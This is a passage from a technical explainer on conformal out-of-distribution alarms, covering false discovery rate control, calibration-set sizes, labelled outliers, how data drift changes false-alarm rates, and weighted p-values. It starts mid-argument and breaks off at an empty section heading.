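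The guaranteed bound is π₀α, where π₀ is the proportion of inliers in the batch. If 40% of a batch is OOD, a target of 0.1 gives an FDR of at most 0.06, so the operator loses some power unnecessarily. Storey's correction estimates π₀ from the number of large p-values, most of which belong to inliers, and relaxes the cut-offs accordingly. Bates and colleagues prove that this correction still controls the FDR for conformal p-values, which positive dependence alone does not guarantee.

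Their theorems assume that the inliers in the batch are independent of one another and of the reference data. Ten consecutive video frames of the same road sign would violate this assumption. The p-values may also fail to be positively dependent when the operator weights the calibration inputs to correct for drift. In that case, weighted conformalized selection can replace Benjamini–Hochberg.

The theorem of Bates and colleagues may not hold when the p-values come from several scores of a single input, because the shared input makes them depend on each other. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, run a version of Benjamini–Hochberg across such scores and flag the input if the procedure rejects any of them. This catches cases that a simple sum misses, such as when an OOD input tends to raise one score by 1 and lower another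 by 1, leaving the sum looking normal. To account for the dependence, they adjust the cut-offs to bound the false-alarm rate with high probability for the calibration set in use.

Like the guarantee for single inputs, the FDR guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues repeatedly split a dataset of credit-card transactions, with a target FDR of 0.2. The average FDR was 0.191, but a tenth of the splits had an FDR of about 0.228 or more. Their calibration-conditional correction lowered this 90th percentile to 0.202, but power fell from 67.9% to 61.1%. On a dataset of digits, the same correction cut power from 41.7% to 9.6%.

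### How many calibration inputs a discovery needs

To flag k inputs, the procedure needs k p-values of at most kα/m. Since the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), this requires

n + 1 ≥ m / (kα)

For a batch of 1,000 inputs and a target of 0.1, this gives:

| Inputs flagged | Largest p-value allowed | Calibration inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 9,999 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 199 |

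An operator with 999 calibration inputs therefore gets either no alerts or at least ten. If the batch contains nine fraudulent payments that look nothing like normal ones, the procedure flags them only if at least one other payment also scores higher than every calibration input. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that conformal p-values may have less power than likelihood-based methods when OOD inputs are few but extreme. However, likelihood-based methods need an accurate model of the data.

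The sizes in the table are minimums. With 199 calibration inputs, all fifty flagged inputs must score higher than every calibration input. With 1,999, each flagged input can score below up to nine calibration inputs. The calibration-conditional correction increases the number of calibration inputs needed. For 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one version of it raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. By the same formula, a single discovery among 1,000 inputs would take about 46,000 calibration inputs.

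Smaller batches need fewer calibration inputs, and a lone discovery among 100 inputs requires only 999. But the 10% target then applies to each batch separately. If there are no OOD inputs and the batches are independent, the chance of at least one false alert across ten batches can reach 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, instead of 10%.

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe ways to get smaller p-values from the same reference data. Cross-conformal calibration does this by using every reference input for both fitting and calibration. The operator divides the data into, for example, ten parts, fits ten detectors that each leave out one part, and scores each part with the detector that left it out. The guarantee is weaker than with a single split. Replacing the ranks with a smooth density estimate allows arbitrarily small p-values but removes the finite-sample guarantee.

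### The Shuttle batch experiment

Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate the full procedure with their software package, nonconform, on Shuttle, a public dataset with nine features per record. They score inputs with an isolation forest, which treats a point as unusual if it takes only a few random splits to separate it from the rest. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a target FDR of 0.2, they report an FDR of 0.18 and a power of 0.99.

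Those numbers come from a single batch, run with a fixed random seed, so the false share of 0.18 cannot confirm a guarantee about averages. Bates and colleagues provide better evidence because they averaged over many splits of the data. They also used an isolation forest on Shuttle with a target of 0.2, added Storey's correction, and got an FDR of 0.196 and power of 98.1%.

Shuttle is an easy case, however. The score separates its outliers well, and Bates and colleagues made 10% of every test batch outliers, so the p-values did not have to be very small. With the same method and FDR target, power was 17.6% on a mammography dataset and zero on the ALOI dataset. The average FDR stayed below the target on both.

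### Using labelled outliers

A bank with records of past frauds, or a hospital with scans of rare tumours, can train a classifier to distinguish these outliers from inliers, then calibrate its score on held-out inliers. The p-values remain valid, but Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) found in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* that this approach can have less power than ignoring the labeled outliers, especially when there are few outliers and many features.

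Their integrative p-value instead combines two comparisons. For each input x, the operator computes u₀(x), the usual conformal p-value against the inliers, and u₁(x), a similar p-value against the labelled outliers. A small u₁ means that x does not resemble the known outliers. The ratio

r(x) = u₀(x) / u₁(x)

is low when x looks unlike the inliers and like a known outlier. Suppose two payments both have u₀ = 0.02. If one resembles past frauds, with u₁ = 0.5, its ratio is 0.04. If the other does not, with u₁ = 0.01, its ratio is 2, and it now looks much less suspicious.

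The ratio is not a p-value, so the operator also computes it for every calibration inlier, treating each in turn as the new input, and ranks the new input's ratio among theirs. This ranking restores the false-alarm guarantee. The guarantee requires the new inlier to be exchangeable with the calibration inliers but assumes nothing about the labelled outliers, which may be old, unrepresentative or even mislabelled. Bad examples reduce only the test's power. For instance, if the second payment is a new type of fraud, comparing it with old frauds makes it harder to catch.

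Labelled outliers can also help the operator choose a score. Liang and colleagues pool the new input with the calibration inliers and pick the model with the largest difference in median score between this pool and the labelled outliers. The choice does not depend on the order of the pool, so it preserves exchangeability. Trying several models and keeping the one with the most alerts would inflate the error rate. The method can also reverse a score that ranks outliers as more normal than inliers, as depth does with points between two clusters.

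Integrative p-values may lack positive dependence, because the ratio for each new input depends on both that input and the calibration set. Benjamini–Hochberg still performed well in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, but to get a provable guarantee they use conditional calibration, a method by William Fithian and Lihua Lei. For each new input i, the operator temporarily adds i to the calibration inliers, recomputes the other p-values, sets the p-value of i to zero, and counts how many inputs Benjamini–Hochberg would flag. If the count is Rᵢ, input i passes when its actual p-value is at most αRᵢ/m. If fewer inputs pass than these counts require, the operator drops some at random. Swapping i with a calibration inlier doesn't change Rᵢ, so Rᵢ contains no information about the rank of i among them. The procedure guarantees FDR control but loses some power.

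### Comparing like with like

Four hundred bicycle rentals in an hour may be normal at 8 a.m. and very strange at 3 a.m. An alarm that ranks only the number of rentals would miss the difference. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an outcome W, such as the number of rentals, is unusual given other variables X, such as the hour.

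The method starts with an ordinary score, such as the gap between actual and predicted rentals. It then estimates how extreme that score is among inputs with similar X, giving nearby inputs more weight, and ranks this estimate among those for the calibration inputs. Because few calibration inputs may be close to a given hour, the estimate also uses the other new inputs, with weights meant to discount likely outliers.

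On a public bike-sharing dataset, they raised the rental count in 10% of the test records and set an FDR target of 20%. With the prediction gap as the score, the results were:

| Method | FDR | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal p-values | 14.5% | 25.8% |
| Earlier localised p-values | 23.8% | 39.3% |
| Localised p-values that also use new inputs | 15.8% | 57.3% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the excess in the second row to dependence between records over time. On house prices, their method had 79.2% power, against 56.5% for ordinary p-values. That comparison favours their method because they defined the outliers as the homes with the largest prediction gaps within each of two price groups.

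Although the comparison is local, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed only as an average over all hours, so it could be higher at three in the morning than at eight. The FDR proof, which again uses conditional calibration, also requires X to have the same distribution in the calibration data and the new data. A change in the mix of hours would violate this, although Wu and colleagues report that the FDR stayed below the target under certain shifts. The computation grows with the square of the batch size and takes up to 30 seconds on one processor core for a few hundred inputs.

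A guarantee for every group is possible if the operator fixes the groups in advance. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) does this for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name its class. Scores vary with box size and with whether the box touches the image's edge. Lee and colleagues sort boxes into eight groups, using four size levels with and without edge contact, and rank each new box only among inlier boxes in its group.

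Their toy example shows why this helps. Small and large boxes are equally common. Inlier scores have a mean of 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones, with a standard deviation of 1 at each size. OOD boxes score 2 higher than inliers of the same size. A single threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 10% of small inliers and no large ones. It detects about 38% of OOD boxes, all of them small. Separate thresholds flag 5% of inliers and detect about 64% of OOD boxes at each size, and the AUROC rises from 71% to 92%.

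For real images, Lee and colleagues measure the Mahalanobis distance from a box's features to the nearest class average. The features come from the last layers before those specific to the known classes, since later layers may discard what distinguishes an unknown object. A giraffe that the detector labelled a horse with 96% confidence got a p-value of 0.002, while a real horse got 0.92. With driving images as the inlier data, the AUROC was 95.1% and 97.5% on two sets of OOD images, the best among the compared methods that use no external model.

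The guarantee bounds the false-alarm rate in each group, not the FDR. It requires a new inlier box to be exchangeable with the reference boxes in its group, and each group must have enough reference boxes for the chosen α. If a car moves from town to motorway and sees more small, distant signs, the mix of groups changes but the bound for each group still holds, unless the small signs also look different from before, for example because of dusk.

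Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their reference boxes may not be exchangeable with new ones, because the reference boxes come from images used to train the detector. They also prove a second bound that doesn't assume exchangeability. It uses the gap between the share of new inliers below a given score and the share of reference boxes below it. The false-alarm rate in a group exceeds α by at most the largest such gap in the low-scoring tail (in their convention, low scores mean OOD). To estimate that largest gap, the operator needs a fresh sample of boxes known to be inliers.

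## What drift does to the false-alarm rate

An operator calibrates a conformal alarm on past inliers and then uses it on future ones. Suppose the past inliers come from a distribution P and the future ones from a different distribution Q. (Q stood for OOD inputs earlier, but from here on it is the distribution of inliers after the drift.) In the car example, P could be daytime images of signs and Q images of the same signs at dusk. The operator wants the alarm to let the dusk images through too.

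### Where the rank argument fails

With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.05, at most five of the 100 scores, including the new one, can be extreme enough to trigger the alarm. This part of the counting proof holds for any 100 numbers. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that the proof needs exchangeability only for the next step, where the new score must be as likely as any other to be among them.

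After drift, at most five of the 100 scores (99 calibration scores and the new one) can still be extreme, but the new score can be among them far more than 5% of the time. If every dusk image scores higher than all 99 daytime calibration images, every new dusk image is flagged, and the false-alarm rate is 100%.

Barber and colleagues show a milder case with real data on electricity transfers between two Australian states, recorded over two and a half years. They used ordinary conformal prediction to compute a range for each transfer, aiming for 10% of transfers to fall outside their ranges. This is equivalent to an alarm that scores each record by its prediction error. With the records in their original order, 14.8% fell outside. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, 10.1% did. The 14.8% is an average over the whole period, and the error rate was much higher during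 a long stretch in the middle because transfers were harder to predict then.

### A bound from the distance between score distributions

The false-alarm rate cannot rise by more than the distance between the old and new score distributions. The relevant distance is the total variation (TV) distance. For a set A of possible scores, compare the probability that an old inlier's score falls in A with the probability that a new inlier's does. The TV distance is the largest difference over all sets:

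TV = largest value of | Pr( s(X) ∈ A ) under P − Pr( s(X) ∈ A ) under Q |

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The bound takes three steps:

1. Fix one calibration set, and therefore one threshold τ.
2. "All scores above τ" is one of the sets A, so new inliers exceed τ with a probability at most TV higher than old inliers do.
3. Average over calibration sets. Old inliers exceed the threshold with an average probability of at most α, so

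false-alarm rate under Q ≤ α + TV

The argument holds if the new input is independent of the calibration set and the operator fitted the score on separate data. By the same argument, the false-alarm rate cannot fall by more than TV either. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) applies this bound when using a model changes the data. For example, honest bank customers might start splitting large payments to avoid being stopped. Barber and colleagues prove a more general version in which each calibration input may have its own distribution.

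The bound covers the worst set A, but the alarm uses only one threshold, τ. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore uses the exact change in the false-alarm rate, which is the difference at τ between the scores' cumulative distribution functions before and after drift. Drift that rearranges ordinary scores without moving any across τ does not change the false-alarm rate, even if TV is large.

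Drift affects the false-alarm rate only if it changes the distribution of scores. A new camera may alter every pixel slightly, so that no new image could have come from the old camera. The TV distance between the image distributions is then 1, which makes a bound based on it useless. But if the network's features hardly change with the new camera, the score distributions nearly coincide and the false-alarm rate barely changes. Applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase their TV distance, so the bound from scores is never worse than the bound from inputs.

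An operator would have to estimate the TV distance between P and Q, which *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls impractical without their densities. Estimating it for one-dimensional scores is easier, but still requires a sample of new inputs known to be inliers.

### A shift of one standard deviation

Suppose the inliers are standard Gaussian in two dimensions, the alarm uses Mahalanobis depth, and the calibration set is large enough for the threshold to be nearly exact. The fraction of inliers farther than r from the centre is exp(−r²/2), so an alarm with α = 0.05 flags points beyond r = √(−2 ln 0.05) ≈ 2.45.

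Now the mean of the inliers moves by δ standard deviations, while the fitted depth and the threshold stay the same. The squared distance from the old centre then has a noncentral chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and noncentrality δ². The false-alarm rate is the probability that this squared distance exceeds 2.45², or 5.99. The table compares this rate with the bound computed from the scores and the bound computed from the two-dimensional inputs.

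| Shift of the mean | False-alarm rate | Bound from scores | Bound from inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| 1 | 13% | 21% | 43% |
| 2 | 42% | 54% | 73% |

A shift of one standard deviation raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 13%, and a shift of two raises it to 42%. One standard deviation is a modest shift, since nearly a third of the old inliers were already at least that far from the mean on a given measurement.

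Drift multiplies the false-alarm rate by a larger factor when the alarm is stricter. With a shift of one standard deviation, an alarm set at 1% flags 4% of inliers, and one set at 0.1% flags about 0.7%, nearly seven times its target. This happens because the tail of a Gaussian thins so quickly that a small shift multiplies the probability of extreme values. The bound is little help here because it adds the same 16 percentage points to any α. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that an additive bound may permit a substantial increase in errors when the target is very low.

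The false-alarm rate also depends on how many measurements shift. If only one of ten independent measurements shifts by one standard deviation, an alarm set to flag 5% of inliers flags about 8%, because ordinary variation in the other nine partly masks the shift. If all ten shift by that much, it flags about 54%. A new camera lens could plausibly shift many of a network's features at once, so a drift that looks small on each feature can still cause frequent false alarms.

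### Drift towards the centre

Drift can also lower the false-alarm rate. Suppose the mean stays the same but the standard deviation of both measurements halves, perhaps because a factory has bought a more precise machine. The chance that a new inlier lies beyond 2.45 falls to 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. An operator could mistake the resulting lack of alarms for a good sign.

This drift makes the alarm miss more OOD inputs. An item at distance 2 from the centre is farther out than 99.97% of items from the new machine, so it probably indicates a fault. But about 13.5% of the old items were at least that far out, so its p-value is 0.135 and the alarm doesn't flag it. An alarm calibrated on the new machine's items would flag everything beyond 1.22.

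*Bayes with No Shame (2026)* gives a less extreme example. The score is the absolute value of a random quantity y, whose standard deviation is 1 + x. In the calibration data, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Later, x tends to be lower, so y varies less. An alarm calibrated to flag 10% of inliers then flags only 5.4%. Its threshold is 2.51, but recalibrating on the new data would lower it to 2.13, so the alarm misses OOD inputs that score between the two.

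Barber and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, nobody can predict whether drift will make the false-alarm rate too high or too low. A stream that becomes noisier tends to produce too many alarms, and one that becomes less noisy tends to produce too few. An operator who knows only that the inputs have drifted therefore cannot tell whether to make the threshold stricter or looser.

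### Drifts that leave a depth alarm valid

A depth alarm keeps its false-alarm guarantee if the depths of new inliers, computed relative to the old reference data, have the same distribution as those of old inliers. This can hold even if the inliers' positions change completely. For example, if the reference data are standard Gaussian in two dimensions, all points on a circle around the centre have the same Mahalanobis depth. If new inliers all lie to the right of the centre but their distances from it follow the same distribution as before, a 5% alarm still flags 5% of them, so it does not reveal the drift.

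Affine invariance does not protect against more kinds of drift, because it applies only when the reference data and the new point undergo the same affine transformation, and drift changes only the new points.

Suppose a temperature sensor's reference readings have a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. After a software update, the sensor reports in Fahrenheit, so an ordinary reading of 20 °C arrives as 68. If the operator also converts the reference data, the reading's Mahalanobis depth is still 1. If the reference data stay in Celsius, the reading is 24 standard deviations from the mean, and its depth is 1/577, or about 0.002. The mean shifts in the table are also affine changes, and they inflated the false-alarm rate because the reference data did not shift with the inputs.

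### Measured false alarms on harmless shifts

*A Few Large Shifts* tests its adversarial-image detector on images with harmless random noise. It sets the detector's thresholds on clean images and keeps only the noisy images that did not change the classifier's answer. The table shows the percentage of these images that the detector flagged. Noise is given as a fraction of the full brightness range.

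| Noise | Threshold set for 1% | Threshold set for 5% | Threshold set for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| 8/255 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 32/255 | 12.4 | 17.5 | 22.2 |

Weak noise had little effect. At 8/255, the detector flagged slightly fewer images than intended at most thresholds, which suggests the noise made some images score as more normal. Strong noise raised the false-alarm rate to 17.5% at the 5% threshold and 12.4% at the 1% threshold, so the strictest threshold again had the largest relative error. Discarding images whose answers changed may have kept these rates down, because those images were probably among the ones the noise affected most.

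Tests on whole batches of inputs have a similar problem. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines a conformal test for shifts in the inputs to tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained to make predictions from new tables of data. When a shift did not harm the model, the test still raised an alarm 50% of the time on average, and it always did so on a credit-default dataset and a hospital-readmission dataset. These alarms correctly reject the test's null hypothesis, because the data had shifted, but they are false alarms for an operator who wants to be alerted only to harmful shifts.

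When an alert also required a drop in the model's confidence, the average no-alert rate rose to 83%. The rate rose from 0% to 62% on the credit data and from 0% to 100% on the readmission data. This second condition can only remove alerts, so it cannot add false alarms, but it can suppress alerts about harmful shifts if the model stays confident while making wrong predictions on new data.

*USAD* (2026) shows that the threshold can cause false alarms even when the score is good. Its harmless shift is CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and its harmful shift is a set of adversarially altered images. The score separated batches of the two almost perfectly. But a threshold chosen by assuming that harmless batches exactly match the reference data can trigger false alarms on small, acceptable differences. An operator who has examples of acceptable shifts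 can set a threshold that allows for them.

This remedy fails when the shift also damages the ranking. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tests seven existing detectors on ImageNet photographs and OOD images with 15 kinds of severe corruption. With thresholds set to accept 95% of inliers, the detectors caught only 15% to 23% of OOD images on average, and their AUROCs were between 63% and 72%. The thresholds fixed the false-alarm rate at 5%, so the harm from the corruption appeared entirely as missed OOD images.

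The choice of test images also affects such measurements. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual benchmarks for harmless shift don't control for differences in style between inliers and OOD images. For example, if the shifted inliers are drawings and the OOD images are photographs, a detector may be responding to style rather than content. The paper's own benchmark uses the same mix of styles for both groups.

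### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

Suppose an alarm set at 5% starts flagging 13% of all inputs. The inliers may have shifted by one standard deviation, as in the Gaussian example. Or the inliers may be unchanged, and about 9% of inputs may now be OOD, with the alarm catching all of them. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that even a single small p-value may mean that the input is OOD, that it is a rare inlier, or that the data are not independent and identically distributed.

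Looking at the inputs themselves instead of the number of alerts may not settle the question, even if the operator knows their full distribution. Suppose that in December, a fifth of the car's images start to show signs with white patches, while the rest look the same as before. Dadalto and colleagues write shifted data as such a mixture, (1 − β) · old distribution + β · something new, with β = 0.2 here. The patches could be snow on legible signs, which the operator counts as inliers, or the result of a sensor fault that makes the images unreliable. If both causes produce the same patches, the unlabelled images have the same distribution either way.

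Let w be the share of patched images that the alarm flags. The alarm then flags at least 0.2w of all images. If the patches are snow, every image is an inlier, so the false-alarm rate is at least 0.2w, and keeping it at 5% or below requires w ≤ 0.25. If the patches come from the fault, w is the power, which is therefore at most 25%. In general, an alarm that keeps its false-alarm rate under both explanations satisfies

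power ≤ α / β

The limit applies to any method that uses only the old reference data and the unlabelled stream, even if the method adapts. It has no effect if β ≤ α, because the alarm can then flag every patched image without exceeding the allowed false-alarm rate. The limit becomes severe as β grows, and if all the images have patches, the power cannot exceed 5%, which is no better than flagging at random.

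Past labelled examples do not resolve the ambiguity either. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) study the related problem of estimating a classifier's accuracy on new inputs without labels. They prove that this accuracy can be determined only if the available information and assumptions fix p(y|x), the relation between inputs and labels, in the new data. In their example, the same new inputs fit two explanations. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. Under covariate shift, some kinds of input become more common but each kind keeps the same labels. The classifier's error differs between the two, so no method can estimate it correctly under both.

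The same example applies to an alarm if the classes are "inlier" and "OOD". Suppose past inlier and OOD scores were Gaussian with means 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of inputs were OOD. The new scores look like an equal mix of the two distributions. If this is label shift, half the new inputs are OOD, the distribution of inlier scores is unchanged, and an alarm set to flag 5% of inliers still does so. If it is covariate shift, an input with a given score is as likely to be OOD as before, but high scores are more common. About 26% of the new inputs are then OOD, and the same alarm flags about 16% of inliers.

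### Assumptions that could restore a guarantee

Any repair that keeps useful power must therefore add an assumption or another source of information. There are four main candidates:

- **A known density ratio.** The operator knows how much more common each kind of inlier has become, and weights the calibration inputs accordingly. *ConfHit* (2026) sets out the null hypothesis this requires, which is that the new input comes from a Q with a known density ratio to P. As Hennhöfer and colleagues stress, the old inliers must also cover every region where new ones occur. If no reference image shows snow, there is nothing to weight.
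- **Slow change.** Recent inliers resemble the next one closely, so the operator can rely on them more than on older ones. This helps as the days shorten, but not on the day a garage fits a new camera.
- **A trusted stream of inliers.** Someone supplies current inputs that are known to be normal, for instance from a test car whose images an engineer checks. Such a stream could show whether the white patches are snow, provided that the test car drives in the same conditions as the customers' cars.
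- **Feedback on flagged inputs.** A person inspects each flagged input and records whether the alarm was false. This reveals how many alerts are wasted, but it gives no direct information about the OOD inputs that the alarm lets through.

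## Reweighting the calibration data to match drifted inputs

If the operator knows how much more or less common each kind of inlier has become, weighting the old calibration inputs accordingly can restore the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose a car's calibration set has 90 daytime and 10 dusk images. In winter, half of all inlier images show dusk, but day and dusk images each look the same as before. The density ratio w, an input's frequency among new inliers divided by its frequency among old ones, is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for dusk images and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for daytime images.

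The weighted conformal p-value replaces counts of calibration inputs with sums of their weights:

p(x) = ( w(x) + total weight of calibration inputs that score at least s(x) ) / ( w(x) + total weight of all calibration inputs )

If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Suppose every dusk image scores higher than every day image, and three of the ten dusk images score at least as high as a new dusk image. The ordinary p-value is (1 + 3)/101 ≈ 0.04, so an alarm set at 5% flags the image. The weighted p-value is (5 + 15)/(5 + 100) ≈ 0.19, so the image passes. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the p-value, so the operator needs to know w only up to a constant factor.

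### Why the weighted p-value is valid

Let p be the density of the old inliers. The joint density of n calibration inputs and one new inlier is

p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(zₙ₊₁) · w(zₙ₊₁)

Reordering the inputs leaves the product of the p's unchanged, so the order matters only through the weight of the last input. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this condition in 2019 as weighted exchangeability. It leads to a proof much like the one for ordinary p-values:

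1. Pool the n + 1 inputs and ignore which one is new. Given the pool, the new input is member i with probability wᵢ/W, where W is the total weight.
2. For each member, compute the p-value it would have if it were the new input. This is the share of the total weight that belongs to members with the same score or higher.
3. Consider the members whose p-value is at most α, and take the one with the lowest score. The others score at least as high, so the whole group has a share of the weight no larger than that member's p-value, which is at most α.
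4. The new input therefore belongs to the group with probability at most α.

The proof requires a known density ratio and a score fitted on separate data. Like the unweighted guarantee, the weighted guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

Weighting corrects the threshold but leaves the score unchanged, which limits what the detector can catch. In the earlier Gaussian example with two measurements, a shift of two standard deviations raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 42%. Correct weights and a large calibration set raise the threshold on the distance from the old mean from 2.45 to about 3.83, which returns the rate to 5%. But a faulty input 3.5 standard deviations from the old mean, on the side opposite the drift, is no longer flagged. It lies 5.5 standard deviations from the new mean, so a depth function fitted to the new inliers would easily flag it.

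### Inputs that the old data do not cover

The density ratio is finite only where old inliers can occur. If ordinary winter images include snow and no old inlier could have shown it, the ratio for a snow image is infinite. The image's own weight then outweighs the whole calibration set, so its p-value is 1. The false-alarm guarantee holds, but only because the alarm never flags a snow image, even one from a faulty sensor.

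Large finite weights cause a similar problem. The p-value of x can't be smaller than

w(x) / ( w(x) + total weight of all calibration inputs )

If the minimum p-value for x exceeds α, the alarm cannot flag x, however extreme its score. In the car example, a new dusk image has a minimum p-value of 5/105, or about 0.048, so an alarm set at 1% never flags a dusk image. For a day image, the minimum is about 0.006.

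Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, measured how often this happens in a related problem, predicting a range for an unknown number. If a test input's own weight is too large, the range becomes infinite. With 500 calibration points and a severe shift, 38% of the ranges were infinite.

One response is to leave out the inputs that reweighting cannot correct for. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) selects the new inputs that the old data represent well and calibrates only for those. It produces prediction sets, but an alarm could use the same selection and pass the remaining inputs to a person. The false-alarm guarantee would then cover only the selected inputs.

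### How many calibration inputs are left

Weighting also makes the threshold less precise. If a few calibration inputs have most of the weight, they largely determine the threshold, and the others hardly matter. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Equal weights give n_eff = n. In the car example, n_eff is 100²/(90 · 0.56² + 10 · 5²), or about 36 images out of 100.

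For large calibration sets, n_eff/n approaches 1/E[w²], where the average is over old inliers. If a Gaussian measurement has standard deviation 1 and its mean shifts by δ, the density ratio is w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2). Then E[w²] = exp(δ²), so n_eff is about exp(−δ²) n. With several independent measurements, δ² is the sum of their squared shifts. If ten measurements each shift by one standard deviation, n_eff/n is about exp(−10), equivalent to keeping about one calibration input in 22,000.

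Pournaderi shows that the typical calibration error is proportional to 1/√n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size, and that for a fixed score no other way of choosing the threshold does better on every problem. The remaining option is to base the weights on a summary of the input instead of the whole input, which never reduces n_eff in this large-sample sense.

The Gaussian example shows how much this can help. The alarm uses only the distance from the old mean, so the operator could weight by how much more common each distance has become among inliers. The guarantee still holds exactly, because the new input's score and the calibration scores are themselves weighted exchangeable. With two measurements, the remaining share is 1/I₀(δ²), where I₀ is a Bessel function:

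| Shift of the mean | Share left, weights from whole inputs | Share left, weights from distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 98% |
| 1 | 37% | 79% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.8% |

With 999 calibration inputs and a shift of two standard deviations, the effective sample size is about 18 when the weights are computed from whole inputs and about 88 when they are computed from distances.

### Learning the weights with a classifier

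Operators rarely know the density ratio, so they usually estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If η(x) is the classifier's probability that x is new, the estimated weight is

ŵ(x) = (number of old inputs / number of new inputs) · η(x) / (1 − η(x))

With equal numbers of old and new inputs, if the classifier gives an input a probability η = 0.8 of being new, that input's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The probabilities must be accurate, not just the classifications, because changing η from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight.

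Estimating the two densities separately is an alternative, but it works poorly when each input has many measurements. Laghuvarapu and colleagues instead use kernel mean matching, which chooses weights so that each function in a large family has about the same average on the weighted old inputs as on the new ones. It also caps each weight, which helps keep the effective sample size from collapsing. On predictions of molecular properties, they report that it reduced the gap between target and actual coverage by more than half compared with existing methods.

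Estimation error weakens the guarantee. Suppose the operator learns ŵ from data separate from the calibration set. After rescaling, ŵ is the exact density ratio for some distribution Q̂, so the alarm is valid for inliers from Q̂. For inliers from the true new distribution Q,

false-alarm rate ≤ α + TV(Q, Q̂)

where TV is the total variation distance. If the operator sets every weight to 1, then Q̂ is the old distribution P, and this becomes the bound for an alarm without weights. Weights therefore improve the bound only if Q̂ is closer to Q than P is.

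*ConfHit* gives a more detailed bound that treats overestimated and underestimated weights separately. False alarms increase when the estimated weights are too low for high-scoring calibration inputs or too high for ordinary ones. At a cut-off of 0.05, underestimating a high-scoring input's weight counts 19 times as much as overestimating an ordinary input's weight by the same amount. Errors in the opposite directions lower the false-alarm rate but also reduce power.

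The operator cannot compute this bound without the true weights, but *ConfHit* suggests three checks:

- Compare averages. The weighted average brightness of the old images, for example, should match the average brightness of the new ones.
- Create an artificial shift. The operator can split known inliers into summer and autumn images, estimate weights from one group to the other, and check whether the autumn p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
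- Change the weights within a plausible range and see which alerts remain.

The first check assumes that the new batch contains no OOD inputs. If the batch does contain some, the averages may match only because the weights were fitted to the OOD inputs too.

### OOD inputs in the new batch

The new inputs that an operator wants to screen contain the very OOD inputs that the alarm is meant to find. If a share ε of the batch is OOD, the classifier estimates

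(1 − ε) · w(x) + ε · (density of OOD inputs at x) / (density of old inliers at x)

Among ordinary inputs, the second term is small and the factor 1 − ε cancels. The second term can be very large for an input unlike any old inlier.

Suppose the calibration set has 999 inputs with an average weight of 1, and the classifier was trained on equal numbers of old and new inputs. A failing camera sends washed-out frames, and the classifier gives each a 99% probability of being new. Each frame then has a weight of 99, so its p-value is at least 99/(999 + 99), or about 0.09. An alarm set at 5% can't flag these frames, even if their scores are higher than all the calibration scores. Without weights, frames with scores that high would have p-values of 0.001.

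In this example, the alarm can flag an input only if the classifier's probability is below about 98% at α = 0.05, or below about 91% at α = 0.01. A better classifier therefore makes the alarm worse at detecting the inputs that differ most from the old data.

The p-values are still valid, but they test the wrong null hypothesis, which is that an input came from the distribution of the whole new batch. This is true of the washed-out frames. When the weights are learned from the whole batch, any new kind of image in it counts as normal, whether it shows snow on a legible sign or a fault.

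*ConfHit* also estimates weights from a whole batch, but this is correct for its problem. It tests whether a set of computer-generated molecules contains at least one with a desired property. The past data include molecules with and without the property, and a molecule's structure determines which group it belongs to. The same density ratio therefore applies to both groups. An OOD operator's reference data contain only inliers, so they provide no such shared ratio for inliers and outliers.

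#### Weights from trusted inliers

The operator can train the classifier on new inputs known to be normal, such as images from a test car that an engineer has checked. Weighting is useful when there are only a few of these trusted images, since with many it would be simpler to calibrate on them directly. Calibrating on only thirty gives p-values no smaller than 1/31, so an alarm set at 1% could never go off. But thirty may be enough to estimate a simple change, such as a drop in average brightness, and the operator can then weight 999 old images to match it. The classifier may still extrapolate badly and give a huge weight to an OOD image much darker than any trusted one.

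#### Limits on the weights

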